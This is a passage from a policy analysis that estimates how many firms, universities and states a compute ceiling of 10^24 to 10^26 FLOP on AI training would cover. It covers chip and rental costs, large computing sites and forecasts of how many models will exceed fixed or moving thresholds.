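A ceiling of 10^24 would cover a different kind of developer. Four models show who these developers are, who supported them and whose computers they used:

| Model | Developer | Compute (10^24 FLOP) | Backing | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre | 6.7 | Swiss public institutions | Alps, a public supercomputer |
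| K2-V2 | Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) | 6.3 | University founded by Abu Dhabi's government | Nvidia H200 chips |
| Falcon-180B | Technology Innovation Institute, Abu Dhabi | 3.8 | State-backed institute | Nvidia A100 chips in Amazon's cloud |
| Olmo 3 32B | Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) | 1.1 | Nonprofit | Nvidia H100 cluster, plus a US government supercomputer for data |

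Apertus is the clearest example of a model that universities trained at public expense. EPFL and ETH Zurich, Switzerland's two federal technical universities, built it with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) and released it in September 2025. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) report in *Apertus* that training the larger version on 15 trillion tokens took 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP. The main run used about 6 million GPU hours, which CSCS granted to the project. At a commercial rate of $2 per GPU hour, that would have cost around $12 million.

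To train Apertus, CSCS had to turn a general scientific computer, which also serves climate and weather scientists, into an AI training cluster. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) describes a production run of roughly three months that used up to 4,096 of the machine's 10,752 GPUs. Engineers dealt with faulty GPU drivers, Linux kernel crashes and storage that could not deliver data steadily. Web crawling from the centre also put so much load on outside networks that internet providers mistook it for an attack. A university that wants to train at this scale therefore needs experienced systems engineers as well as chips, which helps explain why so few have done it. Coles and colleagues call Apertus the first of its kind in academia at 70 billion parameters.

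MBZUAI, a university in Abu Dhabi, followed in December 2025. Its K2 Team reports in *K2-V2* (2025) that the model has 70 billion parameters and was first trained on 12.25 trillion tokens, which comes to 5.1 × 10^24 FLOP. Another 2.7 trillion tokens of "mid-training", meant to teach it to reason and to handle long documents, bring the total to about 6.3 × 10^24. Some of the later training text was worked solutions generated by models from Alibaba, OpenAI and DeepSeek.

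Abu Dhabi's other developer, the Technology Innovation Institute, had passed 10^24 two years earlier. Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues (2023), in *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models*, give the compute for Falcon-180B as 43,500 petaFLOP-days. One petaFLOP-day is 10^15 operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations, so the total is:

43,500 × (8.64 × 10^19) ≈ 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP

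The institute trained the model on up to 4,096 A100 chips rented from Amazon. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would therefore have involved two actors in this run. The state-backed institute would have had to stop training such models, and Amazon, an American cloud company, would have had to stop renting out chips for that purpose. Amazon is not among the twelve companies at 10^25 FLOP.

Falcon-180B also shows that a state laboratory can be close to the frontier for a time. Training it took about a fifth of GPT-4's compute, yet it still led downloadable models in spring 2024. That July, Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which had used ten times as much compute as Falcon-180B.

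Ai2, an American nonprofit founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, only just belongs in this group. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, plus a few hundred billion more in later stages. That took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and Ai2 could have stayed under 10^24 by cutting the training text by a tenth. The whole process took 56 days on a cluster of 1,024 H100s, and Ettinger and colleagues estimate that it cost $2.75 million. This is well above MIRI's figure of $1 million for a run of 10^24 FLOP, partly because it includes post-training, evaluations and time lost to crashes.

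The American government also contributed computing time. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), an accounting of Olmo 3's environmental impact, reports that Ai2 used about 4.9 million GPU hours on Frontier, a Department of Energy supercomputer, to generate synthetic training data. The final training runs for all the Olmo 3 models took about 1.5 million GPU hours. Frontier's chips are slower than H100s, so the two numbers can't be compared directly, but generating the data was clearly a large part of the computation.

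A 10^25 ceiling would have allowed all four of these models, although the Swiss and MBZUAI models were within a factor of 1.6 of it. A ceiling of 10^24 would have forbidden all four, but three of the developers could still have released smaller models. The 8-billion-parameter version of Apertus took about 7 × 10^23 FLOP. Falcon-40B took 2.4 × 10^23, and the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 took about the same.

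### National models below the line

Far more governments have a national language model than have trained one above 10^24 FLOP. Lu and colleagues list efforts backed by Singapore, the UAE and Switzerland, a homegrown Malaysian model, and a partnership of France and Germany with the companies Mistral and SAP. They also count adapting an existing open model as "building" one, and note that it costs far less than starting from scratch. A country that takes this route could continue under a training ceiling, as long as the treaty's separate limit on post-training was not too strict.

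Training a model from scratch can also take little compute. Training *EngGPT2* (2026), which its developers describe as "sovereign", took about 250,000 GPU hours and cost an estimated €500,000. It used a total of 5.7 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1/18 of 10^24 and 1/175 of 10^25.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues compared Apertus with several other public or publicly supported models: Italy's Minerva, Germany's Teuken, Spain's Salamandra and Saudi Arabia's ALLaM. The versions they tested all have about 7 billion parameters. A model of that size would need 24 trillion training tokens to reach 10^24 FLOP, and Apertus, the most ambitious of the group, used 15 trillion. EuroLLM, a European project, has a version with 22 billion parameters, which would need about 7.6 trillion tokens. Most of these projects therefore probably used less than 10^24 FLOP.

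Spain probably belongs with Switzerland and the UAE. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center, a public institution, has trained ALIA-40B, which has 40 billion parameters. A model of that size would pass 10^24 FLOP after training on a little over 4 trillion tokens, less than a third of what the Swiss used.

South Korea runs its national AI programme through companies. The government supplies computing and data to competing teams, and LG, SK Telecom, Naver, Upstage and NC AI led the first five it selected. Stanford HAI counts five notable South Korean models in 2025, the third-highest total after the United States and China, but does not give their training compute. Any that used more than 10^24 FLOP would add a country and one or more companies to the count at that threshold, but no state laboratory.

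Lists of notable models are an unreliable way to identify public developers. Stanford HAI counts two notable European models for 2025, one from France and one from the United Kingdom. It apparently leaves out Apertus, even though Apertus used more compute than any of the four Chinese models in the table above.

### Where "dozens" is true

So far, 22 developers have been identified with a model above 10^24 FLOP. They are the twelve companies at 10^25, the four Chinese companies in the second table, 01.AI, the American start-up Arcee AI (which made Trinity Large) and the four public or nonprofit projects. They are based in six countries, namely the United States, China, France, Saudi Arabia, the UAE and Switzerland. Including Spain and South Korea would make eight. The count of 22 developers is a minimum because it includes only those whose models have enough published detail to check.

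It also combines models from different dates. Seventeen of the 22 had a model above 10^24 by mid-2025, including Ai2, whose earlier OLMo 2 32B had narrowly passed that line in March. Kimi K2, Step-3, Apertus, K2-V2 and Trinity Large all came later. The universities in particular passed it only recently, so a claim in mid-2025 that a 10^24 ceiling would cover many universities would have been hard to support with examples.

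The number of models gives another estimate of how many developers had reached 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. At 10^25 FLOP, 12 companies had trained 33 models, an average of 2.75 each. If the average were the same at 10^24, the 50 to 100 models estimated there would come from 18 to 36 developers. The average is probably lower, which would mean more developers, because smaller developers often have just one model that large. Two to three dozen developers, mostly companies, is therefore a reasonable guess.

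Three universities, EPFL, ETH Zurich and MBZUAI, led projects above 10^24 FLOP. The total rises to 16 if it includes every university with staff among the contributors to Apertus and Olmo 3, such as Bern, Princeton and Maryland. But a ban would apply to the project, and a Princeton professor who helped Ai2 would not make Princeton a developer.

The number of states is smaller still. Even at the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, Rahman and colleagues counted only 18 countries behind their 81 models in April 2024. Of these models, 43 were American, 19 Chinese and six British, ten came from other single countries, and three were international collaborations. At most 13 countries therefore had a model of their own, and at least five of the 18 were counted only as partners in a collaboration.

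Companies trained most of the models in that survey too. They trained 71, academic institutions two and government institutions two, while companies and academics built six together. Stanford HAI attributes 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025 to industry, one to academia, five to collaborations between the two and two to others. Industry's share is similar in that count, although the count includes models of all sizes.

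A ceiling of 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025 would have covered a dozen companies, one of them state-owned, so the critics' phrase "dozens of firms, universities and states" would have been false. At 10^24 the phrase is true of the three groups combined, but there were not dozens of each. Even at 10^23, the number of states that had trained their own model did not reach dozens when Rahman and colleagues counted them.

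## How many others could train above the line?

By mid-2025 a dozen companies had trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, but many more organisations had enough chips to do so. Epoch AI's records, which are far from complete, show 55 sites in at least 13 countries that could have finished such a run within three months. An organisation without its own chips could have rented enough for about $14 million.

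### Chips and time

The number of chips a run needs depends on how fast they work and how long the developer is prepared to wait. An H100 has a peak speed of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. At 40% of that speed, the middle of the range that Epoch gives for large runs, it performs about 4 × 10^14 operations per second. A single chip would reach 10^25 FLOP in:

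10^25 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^10 seconds ≈ 7 million hours

About 3,250 H100s would finish a 10^25 FLOP run in 90 days, and about 800 would finish it in a year. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs a tenth as many chips for the same length of time, and a run of 10^26 FLOP needs ten times as many.

Some teams get less than 40% of their chips' peak speed. The Swiss team that trained Apertus used about 6 million GPU hours for 6.74 × 10^24 FLOP, or 31% of peak. At that rate, a 90-day run of 10^25 FLOP would take about 4,100 chips.

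Newer hardware reduces the number. Each processor in Nvidia's GB200 is about two and a half times as fast as an H100, and the GB200's generation, Blackwell, made up most of OpenAI's capacity by the end of 2025. Developers can also gain speed by using less precise numbers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI training has partly moved from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which doubles a chip's peak speed. If a treaty counted an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one, a developer using 8-bit numbers could reach the ceiling in half the time.

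| For a run of 10^25 FLOP | H100, 16-bit | GB200, 16-bit | GB200, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed (FLOP/s) | 9.9 × 10^14 | 2.5 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 |
| Chip-hours at 40% of peak | 7 million | 2.8 million | 1.4 million |
| Chips for 90 days | 3,250 | 1,290 | 640 |
| Chips for a year | 800 | 320 | 160 |

The last column is optimistic, because some training steps still need higher-precision arithmetic. Even so, a site with 1,000 of the newer chips could reach roughly 10^25 FLOP in a three-month run, while one with 1,000 H100s would need most of a year.

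### What a run would cost

An H100 cost about $2 an hour to rent in 2025. Ai2's estimate for Olmo 3, $2.75 million for 56 days on 1,024 chips, works out to $2 per chip-hour. Epoch AI assumed the same price when it inferred the size of Mistral's cluster from the company's spending.

OpenAI's cloud spending implies a similar figure. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) cites media reports that OpenAI spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025. Over that year its capacity grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips with the same total peak speed). If capacity grew at a constant percentage rate, OpenAI had about 900,000 on average and paid roughly $2 an hour for each.

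Epoch reports that prices have risen about 30% in 2026, which it attributes mostly to demand from OpenAI and Anthropic. That would bring the price to around $2.60.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100-hours | Cost at $2 | Cost at $2.60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 700,000 | $1.4 million | $1.8 million |
| 10^25 | 7 million | $14 million | $18 million |
| 10^26 | 70 million | $140 million | $180 million |

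MIRI's figure of around a million dollars for 10^24 FLOP is somewhat low, but it is the right order of magnitude. MIRI seems to assume that chips run faster than most developers achieve in practice. It calculates that 16 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in 730 days, which requires every chip to run constantly at its 16-bit peak. At 40% of peak, they would take five years. The smallest cluster that the MIRI draft would monitor would therefore take much longer to break the draft's ban than MIRI calculates, unless the operator uses 8-bit numbers.

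The table covers only one successful run. Ai2's $2.75 million for Olmo 3 included other costs and was about 1.8 times what the table's method gives for the training compute alone. With the same overhead, computing for a model at 10^25 FLOP would cost about $25 million at 2025 prices, excluding salaries and data.

Epoch AI estimates that buying the hardware for a cluster of 4,096 H100s costs about $150 million, roughly ten times the rent for a single run at 10^25 FLOP. A developer training only one model therefore has good reason to rent, but a company that will keep its chips busy for years can justify buying them.

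### Sites that are large enough

Pilz and colleagues compiled a list of AI supercomputers from company announcements, news reports and existing rankings, and Epoch extended it to mid-2025. The counts below come from that list and include only single sites that were already operating. They leave out duplicates, earlier phases of sites that later grew, and entries that Epoch considers unlikely. They also leave out an Aramco cluster in Saudi Arabia that can run AI models but not train them.

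| Line (FLOP) | H100-equivalents for 90 days | Known sites | Countries | H100-equivalents for a year | Known sites | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 325 | At least 125 | At least 21 | 80 | At least 125 | At least 21 |
| 10^25 | 3,250 | 55 | 13 | 800 | About 125 | 21 |
| 10^26 | 32,500 | 7 | 1 | 8,000 | 26 | 6 |

The time allowed for a run matters almost as much as the ceiling. A developer willing to train for a year could reach 10^25 FLOP at more than twice as many sites as one that wants to finish in 90 days. Few developers would wait that long while rivals release new models every few months, so the 90-day columns better indicate who would train at this scale in normal conditions.

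The figure for 10^24 is a minimum, and probably far too low. It includes only sites with at least 850 H100-equivalents, well above the 325 needed to train a model at 10^24 FLOP in three months. Pilz and colleagues also listed a new system only if it had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when the new system opened. After xAI switched on 100,000 H100s in September 2024, a new site needed about 1,000 to qualify. These thresholds exclude many university and company clusters that could do such a training run.

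Of the 55 sites at 10^25, 31 are in the United States and ten in China. France has two, and Finland, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Norway, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have one each. Epoch gives no country for the other two. Ten of these 13 countries had no developer above 10^25 FLOP. A ceiling would therefore affect more governments through the large computers they host than through companies that had already crossed it.

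Saudi Arabia's Aramco, by contrast, appears to have trained a model slightly above 10^25 FLOP, but the list has no Saudi site where it could have been trained. Aramco may have rented chips abroad or used chips that Epoch did not find, or the estimate for its model may be too high.

### Who owns the sites

Private owners have 40 of the 55 sites, public bodies have nine, and the other six are Chinese sites with mixed public and private ownership. Epoch conceals the names of Chinese owners and rounds the sizes of their systems. Outside China, the list includes 17 named private owners and five named public ones.

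The private owners include large technology companies and cloud providers, along with some organisations not usually thought of as leading AI developers. Tesla has 50,000 H100s in Texas, which could perform 10^25 operations in six days. The start-up Imbue has nearly 10,000 H100s. Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, two technology investors, own a cluster of about 3,900 H100-equivalents for the start-ups they fund. None of these three owners is among the 22 developers known to have trained a model above 10^24 FLOP.

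The US Department of Energy owns three of the nine public sites, and EuroHPC, the European Union's joint supercomputing programme, owns or shares three more, in Germany, Italy and Spain. Japan's national institute for industrial science has one. The remaining two are linked to universities. The Alps supercomputer belongs to the ETH Domain, the group of Swiss federal institutions that includes ETH Zurich and EPFL. Isambard-AI is in Bristol and carries the university's name, but UK Research and Innovation, a government funding body, owns it.

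If each of the ten Chinese sites had a different owner, the total would be a little over 30. So the claim that a ceiling covers "dozens of firms" is roughly right at 10^25 if it means firms with the necessary hardware. It is still wrong for universities, and for states, because the count is only 13 countries.

At 10^26 the owners are xAI, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, Tesla, CoreWeave and the Department of Energy. All seven sites are in the United States.

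Counting sites understates how concentrated capacity is. Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance on their list and China 15%. Companies' share rose from 40% in 2019 to 80% in 2025 because their systems grew faster than those of governments and universities.

### How much the list misses

Pilz and colleagues estimate that their list captured 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing capacity in March 2025. If the missing capacity was in sites of the same sizes, between 275 and 550 sites could have reached 10^25 FLOP in 90 days. That range is probably too high, because large sites attract more attention than small ones. The list includes about half of the systems behind the 25 largest known training runs. If it also captured half of all sites at this scale, the total would be about 110.

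Either way, the real number is well above 55. The list is especially incomplete for Google, which publishes little about where it installs its own chips, known as TPUs. It also leaves out everything built since mid-2025, because Epoch AI has retired it in favour of a newer database of AI data centres. The largest site Epoch now knows of, built by Amazon for Anthropic in Indiana, has about 700,000 H100-equivalents. At 40% of peak speed, it could perform 10^25 operations in ten hours.

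The count of 55 may also be too high. Epoch AI's *GPU Clusters* warns that owners built many clusters for work unrelated to AI, and that some lack the fast internal network that large training runs need. A few of the 55 may therefore have enough chips but be unable to use them together efficiently.

### Owning and renting

AI developers often train on sites owned by other organisations. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing capacity from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Before SpaceX acquired it, xAI was the only major company devoted purely to AI development that owned most of the computing capacity it used, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*.

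Control of a site can also change quickly. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The deal gave a competitor control of one of the world's largest training sites without moving any chips, and a list of owners would still have shown xAI.

Smaller developers also rent chips. The start-up Magic has used 8,000 H100s in Google's cloud, enough to reach 10^25 FLOP in 36 days. In 2024 the cloud company Voltage Park advertised 1,000 H100s in Texas for one year. That is about 8.8 million chip-hours, more than a run of 10^25 FLOP requires, and would have cost around $17.5 million at $2 per chip-hour. Another provider, Sesterce, offered 8,192 H100s for two years, which would have cost nearly $290 million at the same rate. The length of the contract can therefore matter more to a small developer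 than the hourly rate.

Many potential trainers therefore depend on a few hosts. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's capacity. Meta, with about a tenth, uses its chips mainly for its own products, but the other four rent to outside customers on a large scale. All five are American, so the United States government would have a great deal of influence over who can train, and inspectors could start with these companies.

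Owners other than the big five had the remaining 29%, or nearly 6 million of the equivalent of about 20 million H100s that chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. In principle that is enough for about 1,800 simultaneous 90-day runs at 10^25 FLOP, or 180 at 10^26. Some of these chips belong to Chinese companies. Others belong to newer cloud firms that specialise in AI, of which CoreWeave is the largest, according to Epoch AI.

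### Capacity outside the leading laboratories

Epoch AI finds that the best-known AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory) together probably used less than half of the chips in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI probably used fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents between them, or 20 to 30% of the total.

The estimate is rough, especially for Google and Meta, which do not say how they divide their chips between AI research and other work. Epoch also has to guess how many of the chips sold were already running. If chips enter use three months after they are sold, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025. If the delay is six months, the figure is about 12 million.

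Much of the rest was in use for other purposes. Meta uses its chips to select the posts and advertisements its users see, and Google rents a large share of its own to cloud customers. Smaller developers train and run language models, and other companies work on video, biology and robotics. The rise in rental prices indicates that these uses leave little capacity idle. But owners could reassign their chips to a large training run if they thought it was worth more than the present use. A run of 10^25 FLOP would occupy only about 0.02% of the world's operating capacity for 90 days.

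Developers can also combine sites. Google trained Gemini 1.0 Ultra on about 55,000 TPUs in several data centres. Epoch AI believes these formed two groups, each equivalent to about 4,000 H100s. Pilz and colleagues think companies may increasingly spread training over several locations, because the largest systems will soon need more electricity than any existing industrial site uses. A count of large sites can therefore miss developers who could cross the line by linking separate sites, whether over private connections or the public internet.

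## How fast would the number grow if the line stayed fixed?

If governments imposed no ban, about 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, according to Kumar and Manning's median forecast from April 2025. That is five times the mid-2025 count. A month later, Epoch AI published a forecast focused on 10^26 FLOP, predicting that over 200 models would exceed that threshold by the start of 2030. Both forecasts use Epoch's database of notable models, but their methods differ.

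### Dividing up the world's compute

Kumar and Manning start with all the computing that AI developers do in a year, for any purpose, and had two estimates of how fast it grows. Training compute in Epoch's database had grown 6.3-fold a year from 2017 to 2023. A separate forecast by Romeo Dean put the growth of all AI computing at 3.4-fold a year, based on chip production, chip efficiency and the share of chips in use. They gave Dean's figure three times the weight:

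(0.25 × 6.3) + (0.75 × 3.4) ≈ 4.1

They assume developers spend 40% of this compute on training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. The rest goes to experiments and to running finished models.

The simulations then set the largest run at 5% to 50% of a year's training compute. The range is wide because GPT-3 alone accounted for 46% in 2020, while the largest model in other years accounted for much less.

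The last step divides the compute among models of different sizes. In the data for 2017 to 2023, models in each tenfold size band received about ten times as much compute in total as those in the band below. About 90% therefore goes to models within a factor of ten of the largest, 9% to the next band down, and so on. Kumar and Manning drew models at random from each band until the band's compute was used up, and ran the whole simulation 1,000 times.

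| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32 to 64) | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51 to 119) | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76 to 201) | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103 to 306) | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

These are medians for the total number of models released by each date, with 90% intervals in brackets.

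The totals accelerate because the forecast gives each band of models ten times the compute of the band below. Models in the higher band are also ten times as large, so each band contains the same number of them, about 15 a year in the median forecast. When the largest run grows fourfold in a year, it moves up by about six-tenths of a band, which puts roughly nine more new models above a fixed line than the year before. The medians for 10^25 FLOP follow this pattern closely, with 22 new models in 2025, 32 in 2026, 40 in 2027 and 48 in 2028.

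The intervals do not fully account for the small models missing from Epoch's database. This omission matters more each year, because by 2028 a model at 10^25 FLOP would be far below the frontier. As a rough correction, Kumar and Manning also ran versions that give smaller models a larger share of the compute. In the strongest version, the 2028 median rises to 359 models above 10^25 FLOP but only to 113 above 10^26 FLOP.

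### Starting from the largest run

Epoch AI first projects the size of each year's largest training run by multiplying the cost of the computing cluster, the computing power each dollar buys and the length of the run. In its median scenario, the cost of the largest cluster rises from about $3 billion in early 2025 to $200 billion in 2030. Each dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power every year, and runs start at 100 days and lengthen by about 13% a year. Epoch chose the growth in spending so that the largest run would keep growing at its historical rate of 4.6-fold a year.

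Epoch projects that the number of notable models with a compute estimate will grow by 18% a year, to 162 in 2030. It bases their sizes on the distribution of model sizes since 2010, measured relative to the largest run, and adjusts the top of that distribution. In the median scenario, 11 models in 2030 are within a factor of ten of the largest. Epoch then draws each year's models from the adjusted distribution and counts those above the line.

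Epoch's median projection is 10 models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2026, about 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by the start of 2028 and 235 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median is close to this at the end of 2026, with 24 models, but reaches 80 a year later than Epoch's. One likely reason is that they assume training's share of compute falls in 2027, while Epoch assumes the largest training run keeps growing at the same rate.

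Epoch also modelled two more extreme scenarios. In the conservative one, companies finish the clusters already under construction and then stop expanding, and only three models a year come near the largest. That gives 61 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2030. The aggressive scenario has a $1 trillion cluster and 56 models near the largest, which gives 528 models above the threshold. It would also need about 700 gigawatts of electricity for training alone in 2030, while most projections of total AI demand that year are near 100 gigawatts. Epoch calls this scenario plausible but unlikely, which seems to overstate its chances.

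### Tests against past data

Kumar and Manning checked their method against the counts for 2020 to 2023 at three thresholds, and every count fell within their 90% intervals. This is weak evidence, because they had fitted the method to data from the same years. Some of the intervals were also very wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128, and the observed count was 54. The 2024 result is stronger evidence because they had left that year out of the fit. They estimated 23 models above 10^25 FLOP, and Epoch had found 24, although Kumar and Manning had used the data to set the size of that year's largest model.

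Epoch AI tested a simplified version of its method on years it had held back. Using data up to 2022, it predicted the number of new models above four high thresholds in 2024 and missed by an average of five. Using data up to 2019, it missed by 8.5. Errors of that size matter far more to a forecast of ten models than to a forecast of 200. The test extrapolated training compute directly, so it did not check the assumptions about investment.

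### What has happened since

Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^25 FLOP was accurate over the period that can be checked. Epoch AI had identified 33 models by mid-2025, which is almost exactly halfway between the forecast's medians for the end of 2024 and the end of 2025.

Both forecasts appear too high at 10^26 FLOP. One predicted seven models above that line by the end of 2025 and the other ten, but only three have a published Epoch estimate above it. An older projection was also too early. Rahman and colleagues calculated that if training compute kept growing fourfold a year, the largest models would pass 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and 10^27 by 2026. Grok-3 passed 10^26 in February 2025, and the only estimates that reach 10^27 are unconfirmed ones for Anthropic's Mythos.

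Missing data may account for part of the shortfall. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that half of the models she and her colleagues track at Our World in Data have no compute estimate, including almost every leading model of the past year. Epoch's forecast counts only models with an estimate, so it can look too high when companies publish nothing.

But developers also seem to have trained smaller models than the forecasts assumed. According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that its frontier models had mostly used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including post-training, and in many cases considerably less. Vladimir Nesov replied that the claim covers only "most" of the Claude models released that year, so Mythos and Fable, the company's largest, may have used more. Even so, if a leading developer usually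 stayed below 10^26 FLOP, it is hard to believe that 24 to 30 models exceeded it by the end of 2026.

Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains why the largest runs stopped growing in 2025. OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's pretraining, the long first stage of training on text, than for GPT-4.5's. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs at the start of the year and that a pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP would have needed at least 200,000 of them for months. OpenAI also needed chips to serve customers and run experiments. Training existing models to reason brought similar gains at a small fraction of the cost. Josh You did not expect a new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027.

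The industry's total chip capacity has also grown quickly. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that it has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and Li puts growth over one recent year at 2.6-fold in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. These rates are below Kumar and Manning's 4.1, but their figure also allows for developers using a growing share of the available chips. Dean had expected capacity itself to grow only 2.25-fold.

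Epoch AI's *Our latest work* also estimates that compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI, in line with the threefold growth Epoch had assumed for the largest cluster. The main error was therefore in how much of this compute would go into a single run. At 4.6-fold growth from Grok-3, the largest run would have reached about 7.5 × 10^27 FLOP by the end of 2026. That is 15 times the compute of Grok 4, which Epoch AI still listed as the largest known run in September.

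This error affects the forecast at 10^25 FLOP much less. A company that trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP instead of 3 × 10^26 lowers the count at 10^26 but not the count at 10^25. But growth in both counts could slow later. Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer runs, and thinks compute could grow more slowly after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

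### A line that moves with the largest run

A regulator could avoid the rising count by tying the threshold to the largest model so far. In an example from Kumar and Manning, the regulator would identify that model and, for the next three months, apply its rules to any new model at least a tenth as large. Their median forecast is that this rule would cover 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, with 90% intervals running from 6 to 35. A narrower rule, for models at least about a third as large, would cover only six to eight a year.

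The count stays flat largely because Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run's share of the year's training compute comes from the same range every year. The number of models near the top depends on that share and hardly at all on total compute, so the forecast cannot show a trend. In their worked example, about five models fit in the top band if the largest run takes half the compute, and about 56 if it takes a twentieth. The historical counts don't show a clear trend either, with 7, 19, 16 and 11 models in the years from 2020 to 2023.

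A moving line that covered a steady 15 models a year would suit an office that reads safety reports, since it could plan its staffing. It is a poor choice for a ceiling meant to keep new models from helping people make weapons. Gemini Ultra was the largest model at the end of 2023, so a line at a tenth of the largest model's training compute would have been at 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Grok 4 would since have raised it to 5 × 10^25. A run of 10^25 FLOP that would have been illegal in 2023 would be legal now, and it would produce a more capable model because algorithms have improved.

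A ban with a moving line also creates an odd incentive. The line would never move if everyone obeyed the ban, because nobody would train a larger model, but a country that broke it with a record run would raise the limit for everybody else.

The danger would also grow under a fixed line, because algorithms keep improving. MIRI put the yearly efficiency gain at threefold, and Epoch AI cites estimates from 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold. To keep the same ability out of reach for three years, a ceiling of 10^25 FLOP would have to fall to between 1.7 × 10^24 and 6.7 × 10^22. The lower figure is below the 10^23 line that at least 324 models had passed by May 2025. A ceiling lowered to match these gains would therefore cover far more developers than either forecast implies for a fixed one.

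How long a fixed ceiling would work depends on the ability it is meant to prevent. Nesov suggests that building a model as capable as Anthropic's Fable 5.0 with the best methods of 2026 might still take 10^26 FLOP. He bases this on guesses about Fable's training compute and recent efficiency gains. If he is right, a 10^25 ceiling would prevent new models of that class until training methods became another ten times more efficient. At Epoch's range of rates, that would take between 17 months and nearly four years.

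Some developers have proposed limits that account for better algorithms. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses a suggestion by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, that companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Better algorithms lower the loss even when compute stays the same, so such a limit would reflect progress that a FLOP count doesn't. But pretraining loss doesn't depend on the later stage of training, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, so a limit on loss alone would let developers keep improving those skills.

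### The training that a ban would displace

Both forecasts assume that no ban exists. Epoch AI leaves out any effect of regulation on the number of models, and Kumar and Manning warn that rules could make companies less willing to release models above a threshold. The forecasts therefore estimate how much training a ceiling would displace, not how many developers would break it. That number would depend on who wanted to break it and who could hide a run.

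Kumar and Manning's median forecasts imply that, without a ceiling, developers would release 88 models above 10^25 FLOP in 2027 and 2028, 57 of them above 10^26. A ceiling of 10^25 that took effect at the end of 2026 would therefore affect only about 50% more models than one of 10^26. If most releases stay below 10^26, as Anthropic's did in 2026, the difference would be much larger, because a ceiling of 10^26 would affect few models and one of 10^25 would affect nearly all the leading ones.

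Neither forecast includes the number of developers. At the mid-2025 average of 2.75 models per company, 165 models would come from 60 companies. Sixty is probably too high, since the leading companies release new models every year.

### Training just below the line

Many of the displaced developers would probably train smaller models instead. A ban on runs above 10^25 FLOP would give anyone who wanted the most capable legal model a reason to use almost all of the permitted compute. The compute used to train Grok 4 would be enough for 50 runs at the ceiling. There could easily be more models just below the line than either forecast predicts above it.

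The EU's threshold provides little evidence of such crowding. Epoch AI's list has six models between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, and others fell slightly short. If companies had been avoiding the threshold, the range just above it should be nearly empty. But the companies announced all of these models before the EU's duties took effect in August 2025, and those duties are much lighter than a ban. Outsiders also might not notice crowding, because estimates based on benchmark scores are too rough to show it.

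The chip shortage of 2025 is a better guide to what developers do when they can't train larger models. As Transformer describes, they put their compute into reasoning and into experiments with more efficient methods, and OpenAI released a better model than GPT-4.5 with less pretraining. A ceiling would push them in the same direction and free chips from very large runs for experiments. Models just below the line would then improve faster than past rates of algorithmic progress suggest. But a ceiling might also discourage companies from buying chips, which would slow the experiments. Neither forecast helps to judge which effect would be stronger.

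## What would developers and states have to declare?

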